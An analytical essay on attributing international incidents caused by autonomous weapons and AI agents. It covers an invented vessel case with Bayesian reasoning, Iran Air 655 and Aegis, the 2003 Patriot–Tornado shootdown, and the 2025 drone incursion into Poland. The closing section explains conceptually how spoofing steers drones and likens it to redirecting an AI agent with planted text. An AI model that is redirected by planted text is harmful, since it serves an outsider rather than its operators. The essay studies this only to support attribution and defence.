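# Attributing responsibility when an autonomous AI system causes an international incident

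## The question and the three possible explanations

Attribution means establishing whose system acted, why it acted as it did, and who is responsible for it. Governments need to do this when an autonomous system harms, enters or threatens another state's people, territory, forces or networks. An autonomous system is a machine that chooses some of its actions without a human approving each one. It may be a drone, an armed boat, or an AI agent, which is an AI model with access to tools such as a browser or a command line that carries out a task in many steps.

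Suppose an armed autonomous vessel of state A fires on a supply ship of state B and kills two sailors. By evening, A's foreign ministry says the vessel malfunctioned. B's cabinet has to choose between shooting back, protesting and waiting. The ministry's statement doesn't help much, because A would say nearly the same thing if its admirals had ordered the shot.

### Intended act, error and compromise

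B's cabinet has three explanations to weigh. The act was intended if those in command of the system ordered or wanted it. It was an error if nobody in command wanted it and it arose from the system's design, training, data, instructions or operators. It was a compromise if an outsider caused it by altering, deceiving or taking control of the system.

"Malfunction" covers only some errors. Herbert Lin, in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, describes a computer-controlled missile that misses because a human operator aimed it at a shadow. The missile followed its inputs, and inspecting it would reveal no fault. A's vessel might likewise have worked as its builders specified but been given a bad chart or a careless instruction.

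More than one explanation can apply to the same incident. Suppose a third state, C, broadcasts false position signals (spoofing), so that the vessel's computer places B's ship inside a zone where the vessel may fire, and the vessel fires. C's deception makes the shot a compromise. But if A's engineers skipped the test that would have shown how easily false signals mislead the vessel, the shot also resulted from an error. A's navy may also have known about the missing test and sent the vessel out anyway, because it had nothing else to send during a crisis.

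That last possibility is a tolerated risk, meaning an unwanted act of a kind that those in command foresaw and accepted when they deployed the system. If A's trials had shown that the vessel sometimes mistakes a supply ship for a warship in heavy swell, and the navy judged the rate acceptable, then "nobody ordered this" would be true, but B would still have a grievance against the people who made that judgment. The older literature on escalation comes close to this idea. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 RAND monograph, observes that policies which are not themselves escalatory can, intentionally or not, create conditions that make escalatory accidents more likely. It also describes brinkmanship, in which one side deliberately creates a risk of disaster that both sides share and neither fully controls. A state that sends many lightly tested armed vessels into disputed waters may be doing something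 similar, whether or not it admits it.

### Four questions under one word

People who argue about attribution are often answering different questions. The vessel case raises at least four: whose vessel it was, what happened inside it between the sensor reading and the shot, what its commanders had decided and when, and who is legally responsible.

Lin's essay on computer intrusions shows how much such answers can differ. He imagines an attack on a Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from a machine in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, who is 84. George, a Chinese citizen and a member of a Russian crime group, has compromised her machine from Greece. The head of that group is a friend of a senior Russian intelligence officer, who complained to him over dinner about some activity at a facility in San Francisco but never mentioned hacking. "Who did it?" can mean the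 machine, the person who pressed the keys, or the party that is ultimately responsible, and Lin argues that the right meaning depends on what the person asking wants to do. Someone trying to stop the damage needs to identify the machine, while someone considering retaliation needs to know about the officer's conversation with the head of the crime group.

His scheme assumes that somebody pressed the keys, but with an autonomous system there may be no keypress that corresponds to the harmful act. Instead of one human in the middle of Lin's chain, investigators therefore have to examine both the workings of the machine at the moment of the act and the earlier choices of the people who set it going. Lin also notes that attribution has usually begun only after investigators have settled that foul play was involved, which is still in dispute for A's vessel.

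Each question has its own kind of evidence. Wreckage, markings and radio traffic are evidence of ownership. The main source for events inside the machine is the log, the record a system keeps of its inputs, messages and actions. If the system contains a language model, there may also be a chain of thought, the written reasoning the model produces before it acts. The log and chain of thought may contain nothing about what an admiral wanted, so B needs orders, rules of engagement, intercepted calls or a human source to establish that. The legal question draws on all of this evidence, but it is decided by the rules of state responsibility, which determine when an act counts as a state's own and what the state then owes.

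A has settled the question of ownership by admitting that the vessel is its own. In a network intrusion, that question can be the hardest to answer. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), writing from Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, worry about this in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*. They argue that an aggressor holds back only if it thinks it might get caught. Satellites that detect launches and forensic analysis of nuclear material made that a safe expectation for a nuclear attack, but AI, they warn, could bring weapons that are much harder to trace, or disinformation that hides the culprit. Lin (2016) offers the partial answer that the attacker cannot be sure of staying hidden either, and that this doubt may be enough to deter. How well this holds now that both attackers and investigators have better tools is an open question.

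### Why the act is weaker evidence of a decision

When a crewed warship fires, other governments normally infer that somebody decided to fire. That inference has never been fully reliable. *Dangerous Thresholds* gives the example of Lexington in 1775, where nobody knows who fired the first shot, only that neither commander ordered it. Still, firing from a crewed ship involves several people, each of whom would have to want the shot, misread the situation or disobey, so a shot with no decision behind it is fairly unlikely.

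An autonomous vessel has no crew aboard to decide whether to fire. The relevant human choice may have been made weeks earlier and in general terms, such as a patrol area, a list of target types, or a confidence threshold above which the vessel may fire. The shot that killed the sailors also depended on a sensor, a classifier and the sea conditions that day. A shot without a hostile decision is therefore more likely than it was with a crew aboard, so B can infer less about A's intentions from the shot alone.

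Some familiar clues are also weaker evidence when the vessels are autonomous. If ten crewed ships opened fire in the same minute, B could be nearly certain that someone had ordered it, but ten autonomous vessels running identical software might all do so because they share a flaw.

Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* contrasts this with how leaders have usually read each other. In the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy's central question was how far the Soviet Union was willing to go, more than how many missiles were in Cuba, and he had to judge that from Soviet conduct. People also tend to see intention where there is none. As systems grow more complex, lines of authority blur, until operators, designers and regulators are treated as a single "AI" that nobody can hold to account. The essay argues mostly from history and theory, so it does not measure how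 much worse leaders become at reading intentions. It mentions research suggesting that security experts forgive a machine's mistake less readily than a human's.

A government that wants to hurt a rival and avoid the consequences can exploit the same weakness. It can use an autonomous vessel and falsely blame the vessel, and outsiders cannot easily disprove this.

### An invented example of updating

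An example with invented numbers helps show what B can learn from A's behaviour. B's analysts start by believing there is a 30% chance the shot was intended, a 50% chance it was an error and a 20% chance it was a compromise. When new evidence arrives, they use Bayes' rule to update these beliefs. They estimate how likely the evidence would be under each explanation, multiply each starting belief by the corresponding likelihood, and rescale the results so that they add up to 100%.

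The evidence is A's statement that the vessel malfunctioned. B's analysts think A would say this 90% of the time if the shot was intended, 95% if it was an error, and 60% if an intruder had compromised the vessel, since A might then prefer to blame the intruder. Multiplying these by the prior probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20% gives 0.27, 0.475 and 0.12. Dividing each by their sum, 0.865, gives updated probabilities of about 31% for intent, 55% for error and 14% for compromise.

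Now suppose that A opens the vessel's raw logs to outside investigators instead of issuing a statement. The analysts think this would happen 5% of the time after an intended shot, 40% after an error and 30% after a compromise. Multiplying these by the same starting probabilities gives 0.015, 0.20 and 0.06. Rescaled to sum to 100%, B's new probabilities are about 5%, 73% and 22%.

| Explanation | B's starting belief | Likelihood of the statement | Belief after the statement | Likelihood of opening the logs | Belief after the opening |
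|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended act | 30% | 90% | 31% | 5% | 5% |
| Error | 50% | 95% | 55% | 40% | 73% |
| Compromise | 20% | 60% | 14% | 30% | 22% |

A's statement that the vessel malfunctioned barely changes the belief B cares about most, and even raises it by a point. How much evidence shifts B's beliefs depends on the ratio between the likelihoods. An honest A with a faulty vessel is only slightly more likely to say "malfunction" than a lying A is (95 to 90), but it is eight times as likely to open the logs (40 to 5).

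B learns this much from A's willingness to open the logs, before anyone reads them. That willingness leaves B's belief in a compromise roughly unchanged, because A has similar reasons to be open whether it was hacked or made a mistake. To tell those two explanations apart, B needs the contents of the logs, which would be new evidence and require another round of multiplication.

If B asks for the logs, the probability that A refuses (100% minus the probability that it shares them) is 95%, 60% or 70% under the three explanations, respectively. After a refusal, B's probabilities for the explanations become roughly 39%, 41% and 19%. The refusal makes B only mildly more suspicious of A, because in this example even an innocent A would refuse more often than not.

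If B were more hostile, its analysts might begin at 80% intended, 15% error and 5% compromise. The statement would leave them at about 81% intended, while opening the logs would bring that figure down to 35%. Even with good evidence, a suspicious government can still believe there is about a one-in-three chance that the other side meant to kill its sailors.

### What makes a signal costly

Opening the logs is a costly signal, meaning a statement or act that others believe because it would harm someone who was lying. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, applies the idea to AI. It defines costly signals by the political, reputational or financial loss that a sender suffers for backing down or failing to keep a promise or carry out a threat, and describes four ways to build in such a loss.

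A government ties its hands by making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break. Sunk costs are paid at the outset, such as spending on test facilities. Instalment costs are paid later, such as those of continuing to verify a system. Reducible costs are paid up front but can shrink over time depending on what the sender does; CSET's examples include investment in AI models that are easier to interpret. In the case of the vessel, A would tie its hands by publicly promising to release an inquiry's findings, whatever they were. Handing over the logs is closer to a sunk cost, since A cannot take back what the investigators have seen. A would incur instalment costs every week if it kept the rest of the fleet in port until outsiders had checked it.

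The political scientist Kai Quek set out this fourfold scheme and tested it in experiments. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) found that every mechanism can make a sender more credible when the costs are high, but that only reducible costs do so when the costs are low. It is far from certain that this carries over from experiments to cabinets, but if it does, A cannot expect much from a low-cost public promise.

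A burdensome signal is credible only if it burdens liars more than honest governments. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply this to the larger problem of how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They argue that a public commitment can reassure rivals only if the penalty for breaking it exceeds the gain that even a highly aggressive government would see in doing so. Otherwise, such a government would make the promise and later break it. They also doubt that voters would punish leaders for breaking their word to a foreign adversary, especially if the country profited.

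A's practical difficulty is that logs can be forged. If its technicians could alter them undetected, A would readily open them even if it were guilty. If the 5% in the example is raised to 35%, B's final estimates are about 29%, 55% and 16%, nearly the same as its initial ones. Opening the logs is therefore useful only to the extent that outsiders can verify that they are complete and unaltered, and A largely determines that when it designs the vessel, long before the incident.

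Opening the logs would harm A's security even if A is innocent. Raw logs would reveal how far the vessel's sensors reach, what triggers its weapons and how to fool it, and some of the investigators may report to B. CSET acknowledges this tension between transparency and security, which is why the example puts an innocent A's chance of opening the logs at only 40%.

Patell and Guest raise another difficulty, which they call type shift. Formal models of signalling usually assume that the sender's intentions stay fixed, but governments replace personnel and change their minds. This makes A's promise that it will not happen again harder to rely on, though it largely doesn't affect B's question about the shot, because what A's commanders wanted that morning can no longer change.

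### Accidental and inadvertent escalation

B's belief matters because it may affect what B does next. *Dangerous Thresholds* treats escalation as a conflict growing in intensity or scope past a line that at least one participant considers significant. Escalation is accidental when it results from an act nobody in command wanted. For example, on 24 August 1940 a small group of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the following night, and that raid contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz.

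Inadvertent escalation starts when one side acts deliberately without knowing that the act crosses the other side's threshold. In 1950, United Nations forces deliberately advanced into North Korea but did not expect this to bring China into the war. China's threshold was hard to identify even decades later. Historians long placed it at the Yalu river, but later work in Chinese records suggests that it was the 38th parallel, much further south.

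If A is telling the truth, its vessel's shot was an accident, like the bombers over London. If A sent the vessel on what it considered a routine patrol, through waters where B regards any armed machine as a provocation, the patrol crossed a threshold A didn't know about, like the march north. Each explanation calls for a different remedy. A threat can deter a deliberate attack, but *Dangerous Thresholds* points out that it cannot deter an act nobody chose. Preventing accidents takes better machines, training and orders at the front line, while unknown thresholds need to be explained. The remedies can also conflict, since measures to deter a deliberate attack may raise the odds of an accident.

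The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, is sceptical of the most alarming version of this risk. CNAS (2024) accepts that provocative incidents can escalate a crisis but finds few wars in history that broke out without policymakers' authorisation. Horowitz (2026) adds that predictions of AI-driven nuclear escalation rest on strongly negative assumptions, and that on other assumptions the risks of AI could make leaders more careful about where they use it. Both points are fair, but they leave room for the case that should trouble B's cabinet, in which the shot is an accident and ministers who believe the wrong explanation for it fully authorise retaliation.

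### How an AI failure, or its discovery, can push leaders towards escalation

CSET's *Summary of "Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage"* and the study behind it describe three hypothetical scenarios. In one, a military uses AI in an offensive operation or interferes with an adversary's AI, and unforeseen system failures cascade and trigger accidental escalation. In another, an AI system that is insecure, poorly trained or wrong for the task gives decision-makers bad information, and they escalate inadvertently.

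In the remaining scenario, a government discovers that someone has compromised one of its AI systems and begins to doubt whether its critical capabilities are reliable or would survive an attack. CSET argues that if war already looks close, this doubt can drive leaders to escalate deliberately.

Finding the true cause of an incident can create new tension. Suppose A's engineers establish that an intruder steered the vessel. B may be relieved that A did not intend the shot, but A now has to ask what else the intruder has reached and whether A's other weapons will still work. The obvious suspect is B, whose cyber unit may in fact have caused the shot by mistake while looking for a way to disable the vessel from inside its network.

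Because of the same worry, CSET recommends using safeguards that detect a compromise, involving senior leaders in testing the systems they will rely on, and leaving questions such as what an adversary intends to human judgement. It also recommends that states commit to restraint in attacking one another's AI systems where the risk of escalation is significant.

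## Iran Air Flight 655: an automated warship and the record it kept

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at an aircraft that its crew took for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The aircraft was Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled trip from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, and all 290 people on board died. Everyone agreed that the Vincennes had fired the missiles, but there was disagreement about why.

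The ship's combat system, Aegis, combined a long-range radar with computers that tracked aircraft and could automate most of the steps leading to a missile launch. Captain Will Rogers turned the firing key himself, so Vincennes was not fully autonomous. Aegis also logged what its sensors detected and what most operators did at their consoles, which let investigators compare the crew's memories with a machine's record of the same seven minutes.

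### What Aegis recorded and what the crew reported

The United States was escorting tankers through the Persian Gulf during the war between Iran and Iraq. In 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit an American frigate, USS Stark, by mistake, and the United States then revised its rules so that captains did not have to wait for an attacker to shoot first. By July 1988 Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military and civil aircraft shared, and American intelligence had warned of a possible attack over the 4 July weekend. At 10:13 on 3 July, USS Vincennes opened fire on Iranian gunboats. Flight 655 took off four minutes later, 27 minutes behind schedule.

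US Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the American inquiry. His report, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988), compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony. The codes in the table come from aircraft transponders, which send a number in response to a radar signal. Airliners respond on a channel called Mode III, which military aircraft can also use, while Mode II is for military aircraft only. Distances are in nautical miles.

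| Local time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did, reported or later recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | Aircraft 47 miles away, leaving Bandar Abbas, Mode III code 6760 | An operator labels it unknown and assumed hostile |
| 10:18 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet, climbing | The identification supervisor checks the airline timetable |
| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, still only code 6760 | The supervisor announces Mode II code 1100 and a possible F-14 |
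| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship tells its fleet commander that it will fire at 20 miles unless the F-14 turns away. One officer calls out that it may be an airliner, and Rogers raises a hand to acknowledge him |
| 10:22 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet, climbing | Rogers holds fire. Several men later recall a falling altitude |
| 10:23 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Rogers's air-warfare officer hears repeated reports of falling altitude. Rogers decides to fire |
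| 10:24 | 10 miles and 12,950 feet at launch, 8 miles and 13,500 feet at impact, about 385 knots | Rogers turns the key. Men recall an aircraft near 7,800 feet, some of them adding that it was descending, and one puts its speed at 445 knots |

The F-14 label probably came from a stray signal. The device that read transponder replies listened to one area at a time, which an operator had to move by hand. The supervisor selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, then left the device listening there for almost 90 seconds while the aircraft flew towards the ship. Atmospheric conditions that morning carried radio signals unusually far. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground could have answered, and that the supervisor attached its code to the airliner.

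Nobody has fully explained why the aircraft was reported as descending. Most of the reports came from one petty officer, the tactical information coordinator, who used every gap on a crowded voice circuit to warn his superiors about the aircraft and was reportedly yelling by the end. His screen would have shown it climbing. Fogarty thought he might have read out the range, which was falling, and listeners mistook it for altitude, or that he might have confused the two columns himself. Navy doctors proposed "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts new data to fit what they already believe is happening. The airliner did pass through 7,800 feet, but only 33 seconds after the first missile hit it.

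Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. His own display stayed on the gunboats. One of the ship's two guns had jammed, and the ship turned so sharply at 30 knots to keep the other pointed at the boats that books and loose equipment fell off the desks. The captain of USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, followed the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat, partly because it was emitting no radar signals and he thought an F-14 could do little to a ship.

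### Dividing the blame between the crew and Aegis

The first American account repeated the crew's mistakes. That evening the ship reported a descending F-14 at 7,800 feet and 445 knots (about 510 miles per hour). Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the public that the aircraft had been diving at more than 500 miles per hour, outside its air corridor, and sending electronic signals that identified it as an F-14. When Fogarty's report came out in August, the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* showed that it contradicted Crowe on all four points. An Iranian official who compared the two versions could easily have thought Crowe was lying, though there is no sign that he was.

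The tapes made the correction possible. A courier took them to a naval laboratory in Virginia, which signed for them three days after the incident. The laboratory copied everything except a tiny part of one unimportant tape, and its head of Aegis work called the data as good as any his analysts had handled. Testimony from USS Sides and separate intelligence confirmed the climb and the civil code. Iran did not supply the flight recorder or the wreckage, so the inquiry relied mostly on evidence the United States held.

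Fogarty reasoned that the radar had measured the altitude correctly and the computers had passed it on correctly, so the false altitude must have arisen as the crew read their screens and reported to the captain. He concluded that Aegis "functioned as designed" and that Rogers might not have fired had he relied on the computers alone. But investigators could not recover from the tapes what Rogers, his air-warfare officer and the ship's tactical action officer had done at their consoles. Unlike some logs that AI agents keep, the tapes also could not contain any reasoning written at the moment of decision.

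A system can also work as designed but be badly designed for the job. The large screens that Rogers and his senior officers watched could not show altitude in real time. Fogarty recommended adding an option to display it there, and a way to make the transponder reader follow a selected aircraft automatically. Crowe also suggested showing on the large screen whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. These sensible fixes make it hard to maintain that the errors were purely human.

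Senior US officers accepted the same record but disagreed about fault. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal, and he censured the air-warfare officer for passing it on without looking at the readout in front of him. Crowe thought the report was unlikely to have been decisive. He argued that an aircraft without the F-14 label would still have counted as possibly hostile, and that a climbing aircraft could still attack. He had the censure withdrawn and placed the main responsibility on Iran, for starting the gunboat fight and letting an airliner fly into it.

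*Time*'s *Blaming Men Not Machines*, published after parts of the findings leaked, reported that Navy leaders had feared for weeks that the tragedy would discredit Aegis. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* argues that the inquiry should have looked further beyond the ship. The inquiry's report mentions Rogers more than 70 times but never mentions RCA, the company that won the main Aegis contract in 1969. Matt Jaffe, an RCA engineer who had served on ships in the Vietnam War, told Ding that he had pushed for an indicator showing how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, and had ended up screaming at his boss about it. Without one, operators had to work out the change themselves during combat by comparing readings taken at different moments.

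Ding also discusses a theory from Kristen Ann Dotterway, a naval officer. Vincennes first tracked the airliner as number 4474, and Aegis then automatically replaced that number with 4131, which Sides was using. Number 4474 went to an American aircraft near a carrier in the Gulf of Oman, so anyone on Vincennes who asked about 4474 might have received the altitude and speed of the wrong aircraft. Fogarty rejected the idea that tracks were mixed up on the data link, but his timeline shows an operator selecting 4474 for five seconds at 10:22. At that time the number belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots, very close to the false speed the ship reported. This is suggestive, but it doesn't establish who read what to whom. If Dotterway is right, part of what the inquiry called human error was the crew reading accurate data under a number that had been reassigned without warning.

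### Two accounts of why the ship fired

The United States officially described the shootdown as an honest mistake in combat, which international lawyers would discuss as a mistake of fact. Fogarty concluded that the ship "did not purposely shoot down an Iranian commercial airliner" and that nobody in its crew was culpable. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported that the White House spokesman called the shootdown a tragic accident that resulted ultimately from the war.

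Iran's account of that morning was very different. In its pleadings at the International Court of Justice, Iran argued that the American actions up to and including 3 July were part of "a deliberate policy" to help Iraq, and that the airliner had been flying in Iranian airspace. The crew of Vincennes had claimed in their warnings to be in international waters, but Ding places the ship inside Iranian territorial waters.

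The Iranian charge does not depend on Rogers knowing that he was shooting at an airliner, since it could also rest on the claim that the risk of hitting one was tolerated. The tapes are good evidence that the crew did not intend to attack civilians, since a crew that did would hardly have spent minutes telling one another that they were facing an F-14. The tapes are much weaker evidence of what commanders knew beforehand.

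Fogarty's own findings offer better evidence on that, and they are uncomfortable for the Navy. On 8 June another American warship had challenged a British Airways flight landing at Dubai and ordered a turn that brought the airliner into a near miss with a second civil aircraft. More than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the Gulf each week, yet the ships lacked current information on routes and schedules. Their spoken warnings did not make clear which aircraft they meant, and the pilot of Flight 655, busy with his climb, was probably not listening to the civil distress frequency. American commanders had warned governments in 1987 that aircraft which failed to identify themselves could be at risk, so they had foreseen the general danger and kept operating. Whether that amounts to accepting the deaths of airline passengers is a judgement about policy that radar recordings cannot settle.

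### The ceasefire and the settlement

A common claim is that Iran's leaders believed the shootdown was deliberate, concluded that the United States was entering the Iran–Iraq war, and accepted a ceasefire for that reason. If so, a mistaken belief about intent, which people usually fear will start a war, helped end one.

The timing is consistent with the shoot-down having influenced Iran's decision to accept Security Council Resolution 598. According to IranWire, Ayatollah Khomeini had decided to continue the war, but Iran then changed course and delivered its acceptance late on 17 July, two weeks after the shoot-down. In the text of the acceptance letter printed in the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Cites War's 'Unprecedented Dimensions'* (1988), President Ali Khamenei gives the airliner's 290 deaths as proof that the war was drawing in other countries and engulfing civilians. He does not accuse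 the Americans of killing them intentionally.

That silence proves little about private beliefs, because a government that wanted a dignified exit might leave the accusation out even if it believed it. The court pleadings do allege a deliberate policy, but they came later and from a party seeking damages. Iran was also losing ground. Before the shoot-down, American intelligence was tracking Iraqi successes on land and a renewed air campaign against Iranian shipping and oil facilities. These setbacks gave Tehran reasons to stop fighting, whatever it thought about Vincennes. The downing of the airliner was one of Iran's stated reasons for the ceasefire. A belief that the United States acted intentionally may have tipped the decision, but the letter doesn't show that it did.

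The legal dispute lasted until 1996. Early on, the American president offered the families money "for humanitarian reasons". A US government legal opinion, *Availability of the Judgment Fund for Settlements With Foreign Countries*, describes these payments as *ex gratia*, meaning that a government pays without accepting that it owes the money. But Iran was complaining to the court that the United States had failed to accept responsibility.

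The settlement's wording let both governments keep their positions. In the International Court of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*, the two sides note that the United States recognised the incident as "a terrible human tragedy" and expressed "deep regret" over the loss of life. The text neither admits liability nor uses the phrase *ex gratia*, and it states that the agreement sets no legal precedent. The United States agreed to pay $131.8 million, of which $61.8 million was for the heirs of the 248 Iranian victims, an average of about $249,000 per victim. The rest concerned other business between the two countries, including the balance of a dollar account and funds once held at a Philadelphia bank (Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, 1996). On 22 February the parties told the court that they were dropping the case, so the judges never ruled on whether the shootdown was unlawful (International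 Court of Justice, *Aerial Incident of 3 July 1988*, 1996).

### The Tornado in 2003

In March 2003, during the first days of the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed its crew of two. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* dates the shot to 22 March and Ding to the 23rd. The Patriot system misidentified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and recommended firing. The battery's crew believed the missile was coming for them and had about a minute to decide. The error began in the computers, unlike on Vincennes, where the crew misreported data that the computers had right.

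A Royal Air Force board of inquiry and a Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, both examined the system. The classification software was one of several causes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. Either the Tornado did not send the signal that should have identified it as friendly, or the battery did not register it. The Army had also set Patriot up for heavy missile attacks, but in the first 30 days there were only nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have had to counter, compared with 41,000 aircraft flights.

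Nobody had much reason to suspect that the United States wanted to shoot down a British jet, and the British could investigate the American battery closely enough to describe its missing radio equipment. Iran was far more suspicious from the start and had no such access. Although the Tornado case was technically more troubling for the machine's designers, it was much easier to handle politically because Britain could check the explanation for itself.

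Even with shared evidence, the fix was incomplete. The Army now requires crews to engage aircraft in manual mode, with a person deciding when to fire. But according to Brookings, the Army's manual still allows automatic engagement of anti-radiation missiles and describes it as typical. The manual-mode rule therefore doesn't protect an aircraft if the software again mistakes it for such a missile.

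### Ding's argument about how militaries buy software

Ding uses both shoot-downs to argue that such accidents often originate years earlier, in contracts and design meetings. Militaries have tended to buy software by the "waterfall" method, in which officials fix the requirements first and contractors then design, build and test in sequence. Users mostly try the system at the end, when changes are expensive. He expects this to cause accidents because screens and controls confuse users, designers never hear how crews will operate the system, and testers find hazards too late to redesign it.

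Ding contrasts this with the two theories that dominate the study of accidents in complex technology. According to normal accidents theory, some systems are so complicated, and their parts so tightly linked, that small faults will sometimes combine into a disaster nobody could have foreseen. Researchers who study high reliability organisations are more hopeful. They argue that good training, respect for experienced operators and a habit of learning from failure can keep dangerous systems safe. Ding objects that both lines of research concentrate on the military after it has received the software and pay little attention to the companies that wrote it.

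For Vincennes, he points to Jaffe's account of sending the Navy a requirements document and getting only a single meeting of a few hours in response. He also cites congressional auditors who found that the Aegis tests let crews guess where and when threats would appear. The Patriot evidence is stronger. Testers had identified the risk that the system would mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected it or included it in operators' training. Because the hazard was known and left in place, it looks closer to a tolerated risk than to a simple error or an unforeseeable accident, and it is unfair to blame operators for missing something they were never taught.

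Ding's argument is weaker as a general theory. He studies three accidents and one success, the Air Force's planning software for the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Its developers built it with constant feedback from users, and when it began to fail, they repaired it within 12 hours. He concedes that the success covers a single mission. He does not compare the accidents with waterfall-built systems that ran safely, so his cases cannot show how much waterfall development raises the risk. On the Vincennes, the readout already showed the airliner's altitude rising. A better display would have made the mistake less likely, but Crist's complaint that an experienced officer never looked down at his own screen remains valid.

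## The drones that entered Poland in September 2025

More than 30 drones came down across Poland on the night of 9–10 September 2025. Russia would not admit that they were its own, unlike the United States, which never denied that USS Vincennes had fired. Polish prosecutors spent a year on the case and closed it in October 2026 without identifying a culprit. Their conclusion on whether the drones crossed the border deliberately is secret, but enough evidence is public to test the rival accounts.

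### The night of 9–10 September

Russia was attacking Ukraine with drones and missiles that night. The first drone entered Poland at about 11:30 p.m., and the crossings continued until about 6:30 a.m. Warsaw's main airport and three others closed. Polish F-16 and Dutch F-35 fighters shot down three or four of the drones. This was the first time a NATO country had destroyed Russian drones in its own airspace since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

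Prime Minister Donald Tusk first spoke of 19 drones, and Poland's chief of the general staff later said 21. The final count was more than 30, at 27 sites, according to the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita in *30 dronów wleciało do Polski we wrześniu 2025 r. Kto kierował nalotem?* Gregorík reported in *Poľská armáda ukončila pátranie po troskách dronov zo septembra* that about 150 soldiers searched for debris until the end of October. In March 2026 a coal miner found another drone that may have been there since September. Investigators were still waiting that month for experts to confirm how many drones had entered and of what type, according to Yemets and Mazurenko (2026) in *Poland awaits findings on drones that entered country in September 2025*.

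The inquiry identified the drones as Gerberas. hirado.hu's *Kiderült, volt-e robbanószer a lengyel határt megsértő orosz drónokon* (2025) describes the Gerbera as a cheap, simplified version of the Iranian Shahed-136 attack drone, costing about $10,000. Russia first used it in July 2024 as a decoy, because it looks enough like a Shahed to distract air defences. Russia later also used it for reconnaissance.

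Investigators worked out from the flight paths that the drones had taken off from mobile launchers in Russia's Bryansk, Kursk and Belgorod regions and from occupied territory. Several crossed Belarus on the way. One reached Oleśno, near the northern city of Elbląg, and another came down at Mniszków in central Poland, 300 km from the Belarusian border. Rzeczpospolita attributes the most distant crashes to empty fuel tanks.

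### The house at Wyryki

NATO caused the most visible damage of the night, to the roof of a house in the village of Wyryki-Wola. On 11 September prosecutors said they could not identify the object that struck the roof as a drone or part of one. wPolityce.pl reported their statement in *Nowy komunikat prokuratury o ataku dronów na Polskę*. The next day a United Nations official told the Security Council that, according to Poland, the drones had caused damage in the village.

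Unnamed sources then told Rzeczpospolita that the object was an AIM-120 missile fired by a Polish F-16, and that it had malfunctioned and not exploded. Russia's state news agency repeated this in *Object that fell on house in Poland identified as interceptor missile* (TASS). In September 2026 prosecutors confirmed that it was an allied missile, but concluded that it was an AIM-9X Sidewinder fired by an F-35 and that its warhead had exploded when it hit the building. A military police laboratory established the cause of the damage. Testimony from the duty air-defence commander and command records showed that Poland's operational commander had ordered the shot, as TVN24's *Rakieta z F-35 uderzyła w dom. Koniec śledztwa* reported.

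Nobody was hurt, and the prosecutors found no crime. They called the damage an unavoidable side effect of defending the country, which comes close to treating it as a risk that Poland accepted. They have not said publicly whether the pilot or the missile failed. The public waited a year for a reliable account of one missile, even though the alliance had access to the pilot and the command records. The equivalent witnesses and records for the drones are in Russia.

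### Four accounts of the incursion

Poland's representative told the Security Council that Poland knew Russia had violated its territory on purpose. Russia's chargé d'affaires in Warsaw called the accusations groundless. Russia's representative at the Council argued that the drones used against Ukraine that night had a range of no more than 700 km and so could not have reached Poland. He offered to discuss the matter with the Polish defence ministry.

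Belarus offered a third explanation. Its chief of the general staff said that electronic jamming had sent drones off course, and that Belarus had warned Poland and Lithuania about them in advance. This is hard to reconcile with Russia's claim that the drones could not reach Poland, because Belarus would then have had no reason to warn Poland.

President Donald Trump said that the incursion could have been a mistake. American officials doubted that Poland had been the target, but said that proof that it had been would make the incursion a very escalatory step, the Ukrainian outlet ZAXID.NET reported in *У російських дронах, які залетіли в Польщу, виявили польські SIM-карти*.

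### How jamming and spoofing move a drone

A long-range drone usually navigates by calculating its position from satellite signals and comparing it with a list of waypoints. The signals are very faint by the time they reach the ground, so a jammer can drown them out with noise on the same frequency. The drone then has to estimate its position from its own motion sensors. Small errors accumulate, and the wind pushes the drone sideways. A heading error of two degrees takes it about 20 km off course after 600 km.

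Spoofing can move a drone much further off course. Suppose a drone is flying west along its planned line when a ground transmitter sends it counterfeit satellite signals that place it 30 km south of that line. The autopilot turns north to compensate, and by the time its instruments show the drone back on course, it is 30 km north of the line. The transmitter's operator can then steer the drone by continuing to shift the false position, much as someone can redirect an AI agent with planted text.

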